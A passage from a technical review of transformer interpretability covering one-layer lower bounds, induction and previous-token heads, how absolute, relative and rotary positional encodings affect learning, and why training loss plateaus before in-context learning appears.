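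In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved a related bound for counting. To estimate how often each of three symbols has followed the last three symbols, to within $1/(3L)$, a one-layer model needs $2ph + dp + 2 \ge L/3$, even with feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves bounds for other problems without limiting precision, including deciding whether entry 1 in a list points to an entry that points back to 1.

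In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) tested the intuition more directly by changing only where the information is placed. In one version of their task, each item shares a position with its label, as it would after a previous-token head had run. One layer with one head and an embedding dimension of 4 is enough for this version, with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size $V$. When each label comes one position after its item, the size of a one-layer model must grow in proportion to $V \log V$. With a second layer, the size only has to grow in proportion to $\log V$. Their one-layer solution to this harder version packs the whole context into one long vector and searches it in feed-forward blocks, with no matching in the attention layer.

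The training runs showed the same divide. With 100 pairs per context and 1,000 possible tokens, one-layer models with 16 or more dimensions got over 99% right when item and label shared a position, and under 1% when they did not. Even with 10 pairs and 20 tokens, accuracy with separate positions was only 14% to 22%. The lower bound cannot explain that failure, so training can evidently fail even in models much larger than the bound requires. For 20 tokens the bound requires a size of about 29, while a model with 32 dimensions and 32-bit numbers has a size of 1,024.

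### Giving one layer the missing information

Olsson and colleagues tried the opposite experiment and gave one-layer models access to the preceding token. In their "smeared key" design, the key at each position is a mixture of the ordinary key there and the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, B's position has A's key, so the last A can attend to that position without an earlier layer.

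Ordinary one-layer models trained on text never show the sharp improvement in in-context learning that deeper models show early in training. With smeared keys, one-layer models did show it, and models with two or more layers improved earlier than usual. Smeared keys add just one number per head, so this result is better evidence than the failure of ordinary one-layer models, which could have many causes. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where smeared keys made less difference. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but that larger models may well use other mechanisms too.

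The lower bound assumes that each key depends on a single position, so smeared keys do not contradict it. In the game, a smeared key at one of Alice's positions would also depend on Bob's token just before it, so Alice could no longer compute half of the output alone.

Later designs build in the same shift. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) proves that a single attention layer can look up an item's partner if a filter delays the keys by one position but not the queries or values. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024), the model learns how much to mix each position's keys and values with those of the previous position. One such layer learned induction perfectly, and faster than a standard two-layer model, whereas a standard single layer of the same size struggled. *Test-time regression* (2025) uses the same idea to explain why recurrent language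 models, which carry a running summary of the text forward, perform much worse without a step that mixes neighbouring tokens.

### Apparent exceptions

Some one-layer models seem to do what the bound rules out. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on a simplified version of a language task. The original task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari's sequences contain only a start marker, two names, one of those names again and a second marker. The model must then give the name that occurred once. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads was always right.

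The output of one head is close to the sum of the two names, and the output of the other is close to the correct name minus the repeated one. Adding them cancels the repeated name. The model gets its answer from this addition, so no position has to store the token before it. The task also has only 60 possible sequences, built from six names, and every training batch contained all of them. A bound on how size grows with context length does not apply to a fixed template with five input tokens.

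The result does correct the common simplification of a one-layer attention-only model as a table of rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". Adhikari points out that no such table can solve the name task. A two-layer model with one head per layer also solved the task, but without an induction circuit. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries or values eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy, while removing it from the keys, which induction depends on, lowered accuracy by only about 27 percentage points.

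Another kind of exception depends on what counts as a layer. If the second head in a layer runs after the first and reads its output, the pair can form an induction circuit. The model may be described as having one layer, but information passes through two rounds of attention, and the proof depends on the number of rounds. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) likewise treats a layer as one round of moving information between positions.

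The data can also make a one-layer model look better than it is. If a sequence repeats a block of known length, the model can attend a fixed distance back and find the right token without any matching. If all the training sequences come from the same Markov chain, the model can memorise the chain's transition table. *Attention with Markov* reports that one-layer models can learn such a table, though they often get stuck predicting each symbol's overall frequency.

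### Patterns longer than a pair

Two layers are enough to copy what followed a single symbol. They are less obviously enough when the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, because layer 1 must then record $k$ symbols at each position. The simplest solution is a separate head for each distance. Edelman and colleagues found that their single-head models did no better than predicting from one preceding symbol, which suggested that a two-layer model needs about $k$ heads.

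Rajaraman and colleagues got a different result by training standard transformers for longer, with feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation. Two layers with one head each learned chains with $k$ up to 4, and three layers learned chains with $k$ up to 8, the largest value they tried. They explained this with a three-layer construction for any $k$, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* later reduced it to two layers. The known constructions trade layers, heads and nonlinear parts against each other:

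| Layers | Heads in layer 1 | Feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $k$ | No | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Grows as $\log k$ | 1 | No | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

The constructions with a fixed number of layers and heads pack $k$ symbols into one vector by giving them unequal weights. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, the weights are powers of three, with the largest for the oldest symbol. Two summaries matter at each position $i$. One covers the $k$ symbols before it, and the other covers the last $k$ symbols up to and including it:

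$$v_i = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} 3^r\, e(t_{i-r})}{\sum_{r=1}^{k} 3^r}, \qquad u_i = \frac{\sum_{r=0}^{k-1} 3^r\, e(t_{i-r})}{\sum_{r=0}^{k-1} 3^r}$$

A position is worth copying from if $v_i$, its summary of the preceding symbols, equals $u_L$, the summary at the end of the sequence. For $k = 2$ the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so if the two preceding symbols are "b a", $v_i$ is 0.75 of "b" plus 0.25 of "a". If they are "a b", $v_i$ is 0.75 of "a" plus 0.25 of "b". The summary therefore preserves the order of the symbols, which a plain average would lose.

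The three-layer construction computes $u$ in the first layer and $v$ in the second, then matches them in the third. With two heads in layer 1, the model can compute both at once. With a single head, layer 1 attention computes only $v$, and the feed-forward block computes $u$ from it. The oldest symbol always has more than two thirds of the weight in $v$, so a threshold can identify it. The block subtracts that symbol's contribution, multiplies the remainder by three and adds the current symbol with its proper weight, which gives exactly $u$.

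Layer normalisation ensures that exact matches score highest. Suppose the sequence ends in "b a", so that $u_L$ is 0.75 of "b" plus 0.25 of "a". Its dot product with the correct summary is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, but with the summary of "b b", which is just "b", it is 0.75, so without normalisation the model would attend more to the wrong position. After the model rescales every summary to length one, the correct match scores 1 and "b b" scores about 0.95. A very large beta then directs nearly all the attention to the exact matches.

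The proof also uses relative positional encoding and replaces the final softmax with a simpler function that only sets negative numbers to zero. With $m$ possible symbols, the embedding dimension is $6m + 3$ for any $k$. Longer patterns still require more numerical precision, because their summaries differ by less and less, but a number of bits per weight proportional to $\log L + k$ is enough.

A two-layer model may need its nonlinear parts to single out exact matches of $k$ symbols. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention-only model cannot do this if it has $k - 3$ or fewer heads in layer 1 and its first-layer attention depends only on position. In their trained models, first-layer attention depended almost only on position for $k = 1$, but it depended somewhat on the symbols for larger $k$. An attention-only model whose first-layer attention also depends on the symbols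 might therefore still be able to single out exact matches.

None of these constructions shows that training will find the weights. The training proof in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only $k = 1$ and a reduced model. Training adjusts the positional scores of layer 1, then a single number for the matching strength, and the proof assumes that everything else is already in place. The evidence for larger $k$ comes from experiments. In a two-layer, single-head model trained on two-symbol chains with $k = 3$, the first layer attended to the last three positions, most strongly to the furthest of them, and hardly at all to anything earlier, as the construction predicts. The second layer's attention was close to that of an ideal counter.

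*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) studies what extra heads and feed-forward blocks contribute in models that match by similarity. For copying after a single token, one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks are enough, and the error shrinks as $e^{-\text{delta}}$ regardless of sequence length. Length doesn't matter because the models' positional scores fall steadily with distance, so distant tokens receive little attention in layer 1.

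For longer patterns, Wang and colleagues add heads to layer 1. Without feed-forward blocks, a number of heads proportional to the pattern's length gives a good approximation. Their feed-forward blocks, unlike the one in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, change what counts as a match. A dot product of linearly transformed embeddings can express only some kinds of similarity, but a feed-forward block in layer 1 can compute new features of each pattern whose dot products approximate almost any smooth measure of similarity. A head could then treat "Mr D" and "The D" as equivalent, or match words with opposite meanings. The guarantee is weaker here because the block must get wider as the context gets longer.

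A two-layer model handles longer patterns more easily than longer chains of look-ups, in which each answer becomes the next query. Sanford and colleagues cite a result that, if a conjecture about parallel computation holds, the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the number of look-ups. Without such assumptions, researchers have proved very little about what two layers cannot do. According to *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers*, even proving that two-layer transformers cannot compute certain key functions is far beyond current techniques.

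## How does the model find the previous token, and does relative positional encoding help?

A previous-token head has to attend to whichever token came just before, regardless of what that token is. In "S A C B" the target for B is C, and in "S C A B" it is A. If the scores depended only on the tokens, the same four tokens would get the same scores in both cases, and the head would produce the same weighted average at B's position. Its output then couldn't indicate which token came directly before B. The scores therefore have to depend on token order, and transformers supply that information in several ways.

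### Absolute, relative and rotary encoding

Absolute positional encoding adds a vector $p_i$ for position $i$ to the token's embedding. Writing $M$ for the layer-1 product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ has four terms:

$$s_{ij} = e(t_i)^\top M\, e(t_j) + e(t_i)^\top M\, p_j + p_i^\top M\, e(t_j) + p_i^\top M\, p_j$$

Only the last term compares two positions. To attend one step back, the model needs $p_i^\top M\, p_{i-1}$ to equal delta at every position, with everything else near zero. For 256 positions, this requires 255 separate links. If the position vectors are unrelated, as random vectors are, the link from position 7 to position 6 does not help position 8 attend to position 7.

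A learned relative bias instead adds a number that depends only on the distance between the two positions:

$$s_{ij} = \big(W_Q x_i\big)\cdot\big(W_K x_j\big) + b_{i-j}$$

With relative positional encoding, the model attends to the previous token when $b_1$ equals delta and the other biases and the content term stay near zero. The same $b_1$ applies at every position. Some theories of how long the circuit takes to form assume a bias of this kind.

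Rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which many open language models use, adds nothing to the residual stream. It splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$ it turns the arrow of pair $f$ by the angle $i\theta_f$. Each pair has its own frequency $\theta_f$, and in the classic design these range from about one radian per position down to a ten-thousandth of a radian. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so the score depends on position only through the distance $i-j$:

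$$s_{ij} = \sum_f A_f \cos\big(\theta_f\,(i-j) + \varphi_f\big)$$

$A_f$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and $\varphi_f$ is the angle between them before the rotation. For a head to attend one step back, $\varphi_f$ should be close to $-\theta_f$ in every pair that contributes much to the score, so that all the cosines peak at distance 1. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can produce this offset by turning the keys ahead of the queries by $\theta_f$, the angle that corresponds to one position. The lengths and angles must also be nearly the same for all tokens, or the highest-scoring distance would change with the text.

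### Why late positions learn slowly under absolute encoding

Bietti and colleagues calculated how strong the link from position $t$ to position $t-1$ becomes after a single step of gradient descent. Their analysis uses sequences in which one trigger token occurs exactly twice, the second time at the very end, and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. All the other tokens are random. The output matrix and the layer-2 key matrix have each already taken one step of their own, and the layer-1 key matrix starts at zero. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the vocabulary grows, the link is

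$$\text{link}_t \approx c \cdot P(\tau = t-1)\cdot \frac{1}{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the position of the first trigger and $c$ is the same for all positions.

The factor $1/t$ comes from the softmax. Before layer 1 has learned anything, position $t$ spreads its attention evenly over $t$ positions, including itself. Raising the score of one position by a small amount then raises the attention it receives by only $\frac{1}{t}(1-\frac{1}{t})$ times that amount. At a late position, changing any single score therefore has little effect on the attention, so the gradient is small.

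If the first trigger is equally likely to be at any position, the link is proportional to $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ at $t = 10$ and $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ at $t = 100$, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The same step slightly lowers the scores of all visible positions, so the previous token's lead over the others is exactly ten times as large at $t = 10$ as at $t = 100$.

This matters because later positions need a larger lead. Giving the previous token 90% of the attention requires a lead of $\ln 81 = 4.39$ at position 10 and $\ln 891 = 6.79$ at position 100. If training stopped when position 10 had reached 90%, position 100 would have a lead of only 0.44. Its previous token would get 1.5% of the attention, hardly more than the 1% under uniform attention.

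Bietti and colleagues saw the same order in experiments with 256-token sequences, where the layer-1 matrix learned the links for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later ones. They attributed this to the data, in which the first appearance of each trigger usually comes early. A model can answer correctly if it has recorded only that appearance, so most of the gradient falls on early positions. In the formula, this corresponds to a $P(\tau = t-1)$ that falls as $t$ grows, which would make the decline steeper than $1/t$. Either factor alone would make late positions slow to learn.

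### Pooling the evidence from all positions

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, repeated this analysis with a relative encoding. They add a vector $r_{i-j}$ for the distance to each key and leave the query as the plain embedding of the current token. Attending one step back then requires a link between the current token $v$ and the vector $r_1$. After one gradient step, and again leaving out small terms, this link is

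$$\text{link}_v \approx c' \sum_{t} P(\tau = t-1)\cdot\frac{1}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)$$

The right-hand side sums over all positions and does not depend on any particular one, so the previous token gets the same score at position 200 as at position 20. Under Wang and Sato's assumptions, this score is also the same for every token in the vocabulary.

The sum still contains the factor $1/t$, so late positions contribute as little to learning as before, but they now share a link with the early positions, which contribute most. For example, if the link is a single learned bias $b_1$ and the first trigger is equally likely to be anywhere in a sequence of 256 tokens, $b_1$ receives the sum of all 255 contributions. In the units used above, this sum is 4.48, about 50 times what the link at position 10 receives under absolute encoding and about 450 times what the link at position 100 receives.

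Even if the previous token gets the same score at every position, its share of the attention shrinks as the context grows, because every extra position takes some. With delta = 3, as in the worked example, the previous token gets 0.69 of the attention at position 10 and 0.17 at position 100. Some models avoid this with a fixed bias that lowers the score by a constant amount $m$ for each step of distance. The current position then scores highest, so the model must also block attention to it. If it does, the previous token gets at least $1 - e^{-m}$ of the attention in a context of any length, which is 0.95 for $m = 3$.

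Wang and Sato calculated how the thinning attention affects predictions. Suppose delta and beta are both 1, and a token has had two different successors, one at position 10 and one later. The layer-2 head gives the first successor a score of 0.23. If the second is at position 20, it scores lower, at 0.17. The later successor scores higher only if the two are at most four positions apart, because the thinly spread attention at its position then also picks up the earlier occurrence of the token. When delta and beta are large, these effects disappear and the head simply counts occurrences.

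### What the experiments measured

Wang and Sato trained two-layer models with relative and absolute positional encoding on the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues, using 65 characters, five random triggers per sequence and 1,000 training steps. They scored the models only on the tokens that follow triggers. In the first experiment, which used training sequences of 256 tokens, the relative model stored over 90% of the links it needed. The absolute model failed to store most of the links for positions after 128, even though it had trained on those positions. The relative model needs 65 links, one for each character, while the absolute model needs 255, one for each position, so the absolute model has more to learn in the same number of steps.

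In the second experiment, they trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on sequences of 256:

| Measure | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, positions up to 128 | 82.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy, positions up to 256 | 79.3% | 89.7% |
| Attention score for the previous token, positions up to 128 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Attention score for the previous token, positions up to 256 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

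The absolute model had little chance of doing well on the second half of these sequences, because its vectors for positions beyond 128 were never used in training and the layer-1 matrix had no links for them. In the attention maps, its layer-1 head stopped attending to the previous token after about position 100.

It is more surprising that its accuracy fell so little. The 79.3% includes the first half of each sequence, so accuracy in the second half alone was lower, but probably still around 76%. The likely reason is the one Bietti and colleagues gave for slow learning at late positions. If a trigger and its output have occurred early in the sequence, the induction head can use that record, so the failure of later positions to make new ones matters only when a trigger first appears late. Such sequences need not be very rare, although Wang and Sato call them contrived. If characters were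 drawn independently, one that makes up 2% of the text would be missing from the first 128 positions of about 8% of sequences.

The relative model had its own fault: its layer-1 head sometimes attended to the current token instead of the previous one. In Wang and Sato's proof, the gradient step also links each token to distance zero, which explains this fault.

### Tokens that training never covered

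Wang and Sato acknowledge a drawback of the relative scheme. Its links start from the identity of the current token, so a token that was absent from training has no link to "one step back". At that token's position, the layer-1 head spreads its attention evenly and the circuit fails. Under absolute encoding, the link starts from the position, so the head still finds the previous token when the current one is new.

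In the glorvane example, the token "vane" has to attend to the previous token, "glor". A model with Wang and Sato's encoding can do this if "vane" appeared in other words in the training data, even though the pair never did. This is enough for most cases in ordinary text, where new words are new combinations of familiar tokens. The model fails on tokens that never appeared in the training data.

The fault belongs to this particular scheme and not to relative encoding in general, since a learned bias $b_1$ does not depend on any token:

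| Encoding | What stores "one step back" | Beyond the training length | At a token unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | One link per position | No link | Works |
| Learned relative bias | One number | Works | Works |
| Wang and Sato's relative vectors | One link per token | Works | No link |
| Rotary | The angle between queries and keys | Works | Works if the token's query and key point the usual way |

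In this table, "works" means that the previous token still gets a higher score, though its share of the attention can shrink as the context grows.

### How far the theory reaches

Both theorems describe one gradient step in a model that learns its matrices one at a time, from the top layer down, and both replace the layer-2 softmax with a linear approximation. Under these conditions, the $1/t$ result means that some links start out weaker than others. It does not imply that the model never learns them. Bietti and colleagues note that a large enough step still makes the softmax concentrate on the right position. In the example above, making every link about 15 times stronger would bring position 100 up to 90% too. Position 10 would then have a far larger lead than it needs, which does no harm.

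Longer training can have the same effect. The simplified model of Bietti and colleagues used absolute encoding and eventually reached near-perfect accuracy on the trigger task. The model of Muşat and colleagues also used absolute encoding and learned the full row of links. Its random starting positions probably helped, because they made many position vectors occur both early and late in a sequence, which would reduce the difference in learning speed.

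Large models with absolute encoding also form the circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found both previous-token heads and induction heads in GPT-2 small, which adds a learned vector for each position. It is therefore safer to read the theory as claiming only that relative encoding should help a small model learn the previous-token head sooner and that it lets the head keep working in contexts longer than those in training.

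### Rotary encoding and heads with a fixed offset

Recent language models mostly use rotary encoding, which neither theorem covers. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how rotary encoding produces heads that attend a fixed number of steps back. A previous-token head is the case where that number is 1. The pattern gets its name because these heads appear as diagonal lines when the attention weights are plotted as a matrix.

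They examined Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three open models with seven to eight billion weights. They counted a head as a slash head if it gave a certain offset at least 10% of its attention, averaged over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. This is a low threshold for a previous-token head, which ideally gives nearly all its attention to one position, but it is still far above the less than 0.2% that uniform attention would give any small offset. All three models had slash heads with offsets below 5. They also had heads with offsets of more than 1,000, but these gave the offset only around 0.1% of their attention.

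The heads do not depend on the meaning of the text. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, most heads kept more than half of their average attention at the offset, and many gave it more than before. But the test used unfamiliar sequences of familiar tokens, so it does not settle whether rotary encoding avoids the weakness of Wang and Sato's scheme.

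Since the pattern survives random text, the lengths $A_f$ and angles $\varphi_f$ in the rotary score should be nearly the same for all tokens. Cheng and colleagues checked this by comparing the queries of different tokens before the rotation, and then the keys. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the total squared size of either the queries or the keys, on average over the slash heads. The lengths of the vectors also varied little. Strictly, both the queries and the keys must be alike across tokens, because a query that changes with the token would still change the score. The measurements meet this condition only approximately, since the queries and keys did not always both reach 90%, though both had far fewer effective directions in slash heads than in other heads.

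The similarity depends on both the residual stream, where different tokens have clearly different vectors, and the weight matrices. In the first layer, Cheng and colleagues could trace it to how the two fit together. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings all make roughly the same angle with a common axis, like lines on the surface of a cone, and the query and key matrices of slash heads mostly keep the part along that axis. Qwen gets a similar result by adding a large constant vector to its queries and keys. In both cases, a head that works by position removes most of what distinguishes one token from another.

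### High and low frequencies

With nearly constant queries and keys, the rotary frequencies determine where the score peaks. The following table takes three pairs with equal lengths and sets their angles so that each cosine is 1 at a distance of one step:

| Distance | High frequency ($\theta = 1$) | Medium frequency ($\theta = 0.3$) | Low frequency ($\theta = 0.01$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
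| 0 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.23 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 22 | −0.55 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.43 |

The high-frequency term separates the previous token from its neighbours, but it nearly returns to its maximum at distance 7 because a cosine repeats every $2\pi$ radians. The medium-frequency term is low there, which removes the false peak. It has its own false peak at distance 22, which the high-frequency term removes. The low-frequency term hardly changes over these distances, so it contributes almost nothing to the choice. A real head can combine many more pairs (64 in Qwen) and produce a much sharper peak.

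Cheng and colleagues tested this in the three language models. They divided the frequencies into high, medium and low, switched off the rotation for six pairs in one group at a time, and recomputed the attention. The slash heads lost most of their pattern strength when the six pairs had high frequencies, less when they had medium ones, and least when they had low ones. All three models showed this order.

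Low frequencies help the other half of the circuit, the induction head, which has to match identical tokens at any distance. Rotation interferes with this. At a frequency of one radian per position, the score for a perfect match would swing between high and low as the distance changed. At a ten-thousandth of a radian per position, a distance of 1,000 positions turns the arrows by only 0.1 radian relative to each other, and the cosine is still 0.995. A model with rotary encoding can thus use its fast pairs to find the previous token and its slow pairs to match content. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found this division in Gemma-7B.

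They build the same division into a theorem about training. Their model has two attention layers with one head each, and its task is a version of the item-label task in which the labels are numbers. A hidden linear rule assigns a number to each item, but the items come from a fixed set of orthogonal vectors, so the model can answer by finding the queried item earlier in the context and copying its number. All embeddings share a common part, which puts them on a cone. The theorem also needs a condition on the frequencies. For the pairs that act on the common part, the cosines must add up to a single pulse:

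$$\sum_f \cos(\theta_f\, x) \approx \begin{cases} C_1 + C_2 & \text{if } x = 0 \\ C_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The remaining pairs, which act on the items and labels, must have very low frequencies.

Under these conditions, training layer 1 and then layer 2 by gradient descent produces a slash head followed by a matching head, and the circuit also works on inputs outside the training distribution. The pulse is at distance zero, and training moves the peak to the correct offset by changing the queries. The three language models roughly satisfy the pulse condition. When Cheng and colleagues summed the cosines of the frequencies that contribute most to the scores, they got a similar peak.

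The theorem gives sufficient conditions for such heads to form, but much of the separation is built into the model before training. Fixed zeros in the layer-1 matrices restrict that layer to the common part of each embedding, so its attention scores cannot depend on content. A language model has to learn this separation as well, and the theorem does not explain how.

### Several heads at different distances

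Circuits for longer patterns, such as that of D'Angelo and colleagues, can use a separate layer-1 head for each distance. A relative bias makes this simple if each head $h$ has its own biases $b^{(h)}_{i-j}$, because the first head can have its large bias at distance 1, the second at distance 2, and so on.

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved that training can produce a circuit of this type. They studied a model with two attention layers, relative positional encoding, several heads and a feed-forward block with normalisation, trained on Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on several earlier ones. In the trained model, the layer-1 heads copy symbols from different distances within a fixed window. The feed-forward block then keeps only the symbols that help predict the next one, and the layer-2 head compares the symbols kept at earlier positions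 with those kept at the end of the sequence. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

Matching only the relevant symbols makes better use of a short context. Suppose there are ten equally common symbols and the next one depends only on the last symbol and the third-last. Ignoring the symbol between them gives the model about ten times as many observations to average as matching all three, because that middle symbol would match only about one time in ten. Relative encoding suits this because "three steps back" is the same offset at every position, whereas absolute encoding would need a new set of links for each head.

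### Finding the previous token without positional encoding

A transformer can also do without any positional encoding if it has an extra layer. The causal mask already contains some information about position, since a later token can attend to more tokens than an earlier one. Wang and Sato use this in a construction with three layers:

1. The sequence begins with a start token that carries a special marker. If the first layer's attention is uniform, position $t$ receives $1/t$ of the marker, and a feed-forward block converts this fraction into the number $t$. Each position now holds its own position number.
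2. In the second layer, all positions have the same query, and the key at position $i$ is $C \cdot i$ for some constant $C$. Later positions therefore score higher. The mask in this layer is stricter than usual and hides the current position as well as the future, so the highest score belongs to the previous token.
3. The third layer is the usual induction head.

The second layer has the same effect as a fixed bias that falls by $C$ with each step back, so it works in a context of any length.

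Wang and Sato prove that suitable weights exist for three layers. They do not show that training would find these weights, or that two layers could never be enough. The feed-forward block also has to distinguish very close values in long contexts. At position 1,000, it must distinguish 1/1,000 from 1/1,001, which differ by about one millionth.

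## What changes inside the model when in-context learning suddenly appears?

While a small transformer learns to use its context, its loss usually drops a little at first, stays almost level for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then falls steeply.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, saw in-context learning appear suddenly in two-layer attention-only models trained on a small version of the item-label task. Each context held two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one of the two images again as the query. Each sequence assigned labels at random from a set of five. The models soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there. At that stage they limited their predictions to the two labels in the context but did no better than chance at matching the right one to the query, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$.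 Then the loss fell to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The models also did well on characters that were absent from training, so they had not simply memorised the sequences.

### From uniform guesses to pair counts

On the Markov-chain task, Edelman and colleagues compared the predictions of a two-layer attention-only transformer with those of three known strategies throughout training. The model passed through the strategies from simplest to most complex. At first it gave every symbol the same probability. After a quick drop in loss, it predicted each symbol by how often that symbol had occurred in the sequence so far, regardless of what came before it. It stayed close to this strategy for a long time, until a second quick drop in loss, after which it predicted each symbol by how often it had followed the current symbol, as a statistical induction head does.

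The table applies the three strategies to the earlier example, "a b a b b a b a a b a". The last column gives the average loss in long sequences of two symbols when all transition tables are equally likely.

| Strategy | Probability that "b" comes next | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Symbol frequencies | 5/11 = 0.45 | 0.564 |
| Pair frequencies | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.481 |

Counting single symbols is enough to get about 60% of the possible improvement. This doesn't require a previous-token head, because a head that attends evenly to the whole sequence can do the counting.

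Models go through more stages when the patterns are longer. When the next symbol depended on the last two, models with three heads per layer first guessed uniformly, then predicted from the frequencies of single symbols, then of pairs, and finally of triples.

### Why training stalls at a partial answer

Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the middle stage slows learning. They trained models on chains in which counting single symbols is no better than guessing, such as two-symbol chains where both symbols are equally likely to repeat. These models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when the test sequences came from the original task.

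A stronger learning signal on the altered chains could explain part of the speed-up. If the probability of repeating is uniformly random, pair counting lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.500 on those chains. On the original chains, a model that already counts single symbols lowers its loss only from 0.564 to 0.481 by counting pairs.

To find a cause, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to two sets of numbers and left out the softmax. The weight $v_r$ says how much layer 1 copies from $r$ steps back, and $W(a, b)$ says how well a current symbol $a$ matches a copied symbol $b$. The logit for symbol $i$ at position $p$ is

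$$z_p(i) = \sum_{j \le p} \mathbf{1}[t_j = i] \sum_{r \ge 0} v_r\, W(t_p, t_{j-r})$$

To count pairs, the model needs $v_1$ to be the only non-zero weight and $W$ to be non-zero only where the two symbols are the same. To count single symbols, it needs only $v_0$, with all entries of $W$ equal.

If all the parameters start out equal, the first gradient step already improves $W$, because the entries for identical symbols grow about four times as much as the others. But the same step moves layer 1 in the wrong direction, raising $v_0$ the most and the weights for earlier positions by progressively less. $v_1$ becomes the largest only in the second step, when $W$ has begun to favour matches. If the steps are small, $W$ stays nearly uniform while layer 1 puts more weight on the current token, so the model counts single symbols.

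Edelman and colleagues believe that something similar happens in the full transformer. The calculation predicts that layer 1 will temporarily favour tokens an odd number of steps back, although only one step back is useful. The transformer showed this pattern shortly before its second drop, which supports their view. But the reduced model spends little or no time counting single symbols, so it can't explain the length of the transformer's plateau.

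Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus through the gradient. For any weight $\theta$, the gradient is an average, over sequences, of the prediction error times the effect of that weight on the prediction:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(P_\theta - P_{\text{true}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \log P_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

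Suppose a model counts pairs, but the next symbol depends on the last two symbols. Its predictions are wrong in most individual cases but right on average over all cases with the same last symbol. A small change to any weight also affects the predictions in a way that depends only on the last symbol, because layer 2 doesn't yet use the heads that attend further back, and the softmax hardly responds to changes at positions with almost no attention. The errors therefore cancel in the gradient, which is close to zero even though a better solution exists.

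The cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely strong attention. The proof describes a fixed point in training, so it explains why a model slows down there but not how it moves past that point. In an experiment with five symbols and sequences of 32 tokens, Varre and colleagues observed this transition. Both layer-1 heads first attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, which made one of them redundant. The loss dropped again when the second head switched to the token two positions back. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes the same general course, in which heads first compete for the most useful pattern and then specialise one after another.

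### A partial answer that helps

In the item-label task, learning a partial solution can help a model learn the full one. Reddy used contexts of eight item-label pairs, with 32 possible labels. A model that guesses among all the labels is right one time in 32, while one that picks a random label from the context is right about one time in eight. Accuracy rose slowly towards one in eight, then jumped to nearly 100%.

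During the slow phase before the jump, the model became more likely to answer with some label from the context, and the query's total attention to labels in layer 2 rose. Attention to the previous token in layer 1 and the query's attention to the correct label in layer 2 changed only at the jump. These two kinds of attention are the two halves of the induction circuit. The pattern was nearly identical in all six runs.

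To test whether the jump depends on the early rise in attention to labels, Reddy replaced the two attention layers with three trainable numbers. Two were delta and beta, and the third set how strongly the query favoured labels over items in general. Together with the usual feed-forward classifier, these numbers reproduced the jump, even when Reddy fixed the third at zero. The query therefore doesn't have to learn to attend to labels before the jump can happen.

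Reddy then simplified the classifier too, to a single strength w, and obtained a loss that can be written in three lines. With $N$ pairs in the context and $M$ possible labels,

$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\big(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (M-N)\,e^{-z'}\big)$$

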